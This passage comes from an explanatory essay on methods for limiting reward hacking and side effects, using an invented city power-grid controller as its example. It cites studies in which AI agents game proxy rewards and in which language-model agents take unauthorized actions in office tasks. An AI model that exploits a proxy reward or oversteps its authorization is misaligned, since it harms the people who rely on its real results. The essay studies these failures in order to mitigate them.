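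The result offers little evidence about a third trick. If the robot could also smear dust over the sensor, the equation would need another term, and without it the robot could avoid every penalty while delivering nothing. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes the general objection that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints.

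A constraint that keeps each line within its own limit, like the runtime shield in Malik's grid study, has the same weakness in the invented city with two 100 MW lines, because the cheapest dispatch already satisfies that constraint.

Researchers have proposed several methods that don't depend on a list of what to protect. In the city, the cheapest dispatch imports all 150 MW and the secure one imports 100 MW. Each megawatt above 100 saves $30 an hour. A method passes a simple test if the controller stops at 100 MW even though nobody has mentioned line failures.

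### Charging for lost options

Some methods penalize side effects in general. Language-model agents do cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized actions, such as writing to the wrong object, in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of those that achieved the user's goal.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent its ordinary reward minus β times a penalty. The penalty compares the agent's present state x with a baseline state b:

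penalty = average over all states y of max(R(b, y) − R(x, y), 0).

Here R(x, y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y, from 0 if it can't reach y to 1 if it is already there. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state with that vase intact, so the penalty counts all of those states.

The choice of baseline affects how the agent behaves. With the starting state as the baseline, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, since eating is irreversible. With a baseline in which the agent had never acted, an agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a belt, then put the vase back to be smashed, because it would have been smashed if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at only the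 latest step.

With that baseline, relative reachability did well in all three main test environments, including the puzzle in which an agent can trap a box in a corner. But they chose β separately for each environment by checking the hidden performance score, which a designer would not have. The exact calculation is also too slow for environments much larger than these small grids.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) uses a set of auxiliary goals instead of a set of states. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give its formula as

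R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀),

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most that the agent could still earn towards auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and a₀ is doing nothing. The agent pays for any large change in what it could achieve, up or down.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people want. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that includes this work, reports that even randomly generated goals made agents cautious but still effective. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended the method to a much more complicated game, using just one auxiliary goal that a neural network derived from random exploration.

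Overman and Bayati list three limitations: the Q-values are hard to compute, there is no principled way to choose λ, and the method does not guarantee any particular rate of violations. Their own variant, which adjusts λ whenever violations occur, substantially reduced ethical violations in a set of text-based games while preserving reward. But it needs something that can recognize a violation, and that is missing when nobody has thought of the margin.

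Both kinds of penalty work badly for the city's power lines. The controller can raise imports to 150 MW and lower them again at any time, so a penalty that counts only irreversible changes is zero. A penalty that also counts delays discourages raising imports from 100 to 150 MW, but it also discourages lowering them from 150 to 100, so it would help preserve an unsafe dispatch if the city started with one. Adding line failures to the simulator may make little difference, because power eventually returns after a blackout. An auxiliary goal of supplying the city after a line failure would work, but only someone who had already thought of the margin would include it.

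These penalties are better suited to margins that are hard to rebuild. If the controller dismantled the local plant to save money, it could no longer reach any state in which the plant runs, so the penalty would be large. But the penalties also discourage permanent changes that people want, such as replacing an old line.

### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* starts from the idea that designers choose a reward because it works in the situations they have in mind. A robot can then ask which true goals would have led a competent designer to write this reward. The probability of a true goal w is proportional to

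P(w) × exp(βV(w)) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of goal w before anyone sees the written reward. V(w) is how well a robot that follows the written reward would do in training, as measured by w. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer might have written, and β is the designer's assumed skill.

The paper tests this on a simulated robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer forgot about lava, which is absent from training but covers 5% of the test map. The robot has no lava detector, only numerical readings for each patch of ground. A reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot treats them as equally likely. It then samples likely goals, scores each route by the goal under which it does worst, and takes the route with the best score, which avoids the lava. The method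 worked less well when the designer's reward relied on software that first sorted all ground into the known types.

Suppose the designers in the city have one of two goals, equally likely at first. One is to save money. The other also counts each hour with imports above 100 MW as a $10,000 loss. The designers write a reward for saving money.

If demand in training is always 90 MW, importing everything is best under both goals, so the written reward leaves them equally likely. When demand later rises to 150 MW, importing all of it is worth $4,500 an hour under the first goal and −$5,500 under the second, while importing 100 MW is worth $3,000 under both. A controller that plans for the worst case therefore stops at 100 MW and passes the test. It gives up $1,500 an hour, which is what the margin normally costs.

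The result is the opposite if demand in training is already 150 MW, because the written reward then makes the controller import all of it during training. Designers who cared about line failures would have done far better with a reward that penalized high imports. With β = 1 and money in thousands of dollars, the formula gives a probability of about 1 in 4,000 that they cared. With a probability that low, the controller would almost certainly import 150 MW.

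Krakovna and colleagues point out that the method assumes the written reward is correct for the training environment. The method can protect a margin that the system had no reason to use in training, but if the system used up a margin in training, the method treats it as one the designers didn't want.

*Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges that a robot this cautious also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The method also requires that the possible goals include one close to the true goal. If none of them depends on what happens after a line failure, uncertainty about the goal won't make the controller more cautious about line failures.

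### Sampling from the better actions

Another approach is to optimize less hard. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with a system that is told to make money on the stock market and does not account for whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer needs a base distribution of actions, such as a record of what human operators do. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. Each action is then at most 1/q times as likely as it was for the operators, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times theirs. This bound holds even for kinds of harm that nobody has listed. Cross and colleagues recommend designs of this type instead of relying only on training before deployment.

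Suppose that the city's operators imported 80 MW in 90% of hours, 100 MW in 9% and 150 MW in 1%, and that a line fails once every 5,000 hours on average. The table shows what quantilizers trained on the operators' records would do.

| q | Hours at 150 MW | Average cost per hour | Average time between blackouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the operators) | 1% | $5,025 | 500,000 hours |
| 0.5 | 2% | $4,950 | 250,000 hours |
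| 0.1 | 10% | $4,350 | 50,000 hours |
| 0.01 | 100% | $3,000 | 5,000 hours |

The blackout rate rises by the full factor of 1/q in every row, the most the guarantee allows, because the unsafe hours are also the cheapest. Always importing 100 MW would cost $4,500 and prevent blackouts from single line failures, so the quantilizer with q = 0.1 saves only $150 an hour by running unsafely a tenth of the time.

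The guarantee also weakens when harm depends on a series of choices. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes three choices in a row, a harmful sequence can become 1,000 times as likely as it was when the operators made the choices.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out a related limit of best-of-n sampling, which can only return an output that the base model produced. The chance of finding a rare exploit therefore depends on how common the exploit was and on the number of draws. A controller that draws 75 dispatches from the operators' records and picks the cheapest has about a 53% chance of importing 150 MW.

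*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection, which favours high scores without always taking the highest, on models that control robots. The system chose among 75 candidate actions at a time. When its predictions understated the robot's response to commands, soft selection raised safe completions from 48.7% to 53.0% and reduced safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The improvements were smaller when the predictions contained random noise, and no single degree of softness was best throughout. The paper calls the method a modest mitigation, which seems right.

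A more selective form of caution may work better. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers and reports that this resists reward hacking better than soft selection does. But it tests this mostly on mathematics and reasoning, where an answer key covers everything that matters.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues use people's existing behaviour differently, by starting with a base policy that people trust. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations that this policy encounters. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy does. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes under normal driving, but the correlation no longer holds when self-driving cars block a ramp.

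Their method maximizes

J(π) − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²,

where J(π) is the proxy reward of the new policy and σ is how much the proxy varies under the base policy. The quantity χ² measures how differently the two policies behave. For a policy that always does something the base policy does 1% of the time, χ² is 99. If the base policy never does it, χ² is infinite.

Laidlaw and colleagues compare the situations the policies reach as well as the actions they choose. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin each time looked like a small change in behaviour but eventually led to very different glucose levels.

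The table gives the true reward in their experiments, where higher is better. Three of the tasks come from Pan and colleagues' simulations, but the glucose task now has patient health as its true reward and a proxy that favours spending less on insulin.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
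| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not given |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all five tasks. In traffic and glucose control, it also achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the epidemic task, where the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions, it achieved only 11%. Staying close to the base policy kept the omitted cost from getting worse but could do little to reduce it.

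These figures somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because they use the penalty weight that gave the best true reward in each task. Choosing the weight this way requires measuring the true reward, and a designer who could do that well would have little need for a proxy.

Suppose the city's operators imported 80 MW in 90% of hours and 100 MW in the rest. Importing 150 MW, which they never did, now makes χ² infinite, so even a tiny penalty weight rules it out. The controller can still import 100 MW all the time, which saves $540 an hour compared with the operators. The penalty passes the test because the operators' habits contain information about the margin that the objective lacks.

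But the formula gives a recommended weight of zero here, because the operators always kept the margin. Their records contain no hour in which cheaper operation was worse, so the proxy and the true reward agree perfectly in them and r is 1. The theorem behind the method still holds, but only because it excludes policies that do things the base policy never does. Engineers would have to enforce that exclusion separately.

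Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found this problem in practice too. Policies trained with the original method still visited some situations that the base policy never did, because the neural network that estimated the difference between policies had too little training. More training greatly reduced these visits. In the epidemic and glucose tasks, they detected no such visits, but they warn that the network may have missed rare events.

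Liu and colleagues instead train a policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation, r, with the proxy, which improved the worst-case results. A version that also assumed a known list of reward features lost much of its advantage when the true reward depended on features outside the list, while the version without a list was hardly affected. Both versions still require a guess at r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

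Any method that stays close to a trusted policy is only as good as that policy. If the city's operators had routinely imported 150 MW, the controller would have learned to do the same. It would also be slow to adopt a safe strategy that the operators had never tried, such as using a large battery to cover the loss of a line.

### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people keep the objective short but change it as the world changes. At regular intervals, people would check the current state and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. The proxy should contain the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where a unit of resource currently adds the most true utility.

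In the content example, people would need to step in at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each round of optimization raises true utility under these conditions:

- The robot wastes nothing, so it gives up an omitted attribute only to gain more of one in the proxy.
- The proxy values its attributes as people do, with the omitted attributes held at their present levels.
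- The robot changes the world slowly enough that people can update the proxy before the ranking of sensitivities changes.
- Utility and cost change smoothly, without sudden jumps, and extra amounts of an attribute bring diminishing returns.

People must also keep the ability to intervene. These conditions guarantee improvement but not the best result. To achieve the best result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine proxy updates with a robot that leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. If each new proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, the robot keeps shifting resources from the least sensitive to the most sensitive, and the world converges to the best possible state.

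The city does not meet the smoothness condition, because a line failure suddenly becomes dangerous once imports pass 100 MW. The engineers therefore get no gradual warning that the margin has started to matter more than the savings.

A weekly review would also come much too late. If the controller raises imports by 10 MW an hour from 80 MW, it passes the safe limit after two hours and reaches 150 MW after seven. Limiting how fast the controller may change the dispatch could help.

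Even an hourly review would fail unless the engineers thought to ask what would happen if a line went down. The proposal is most useful when people can recognize what matters in the current state but can't list it all in advance.
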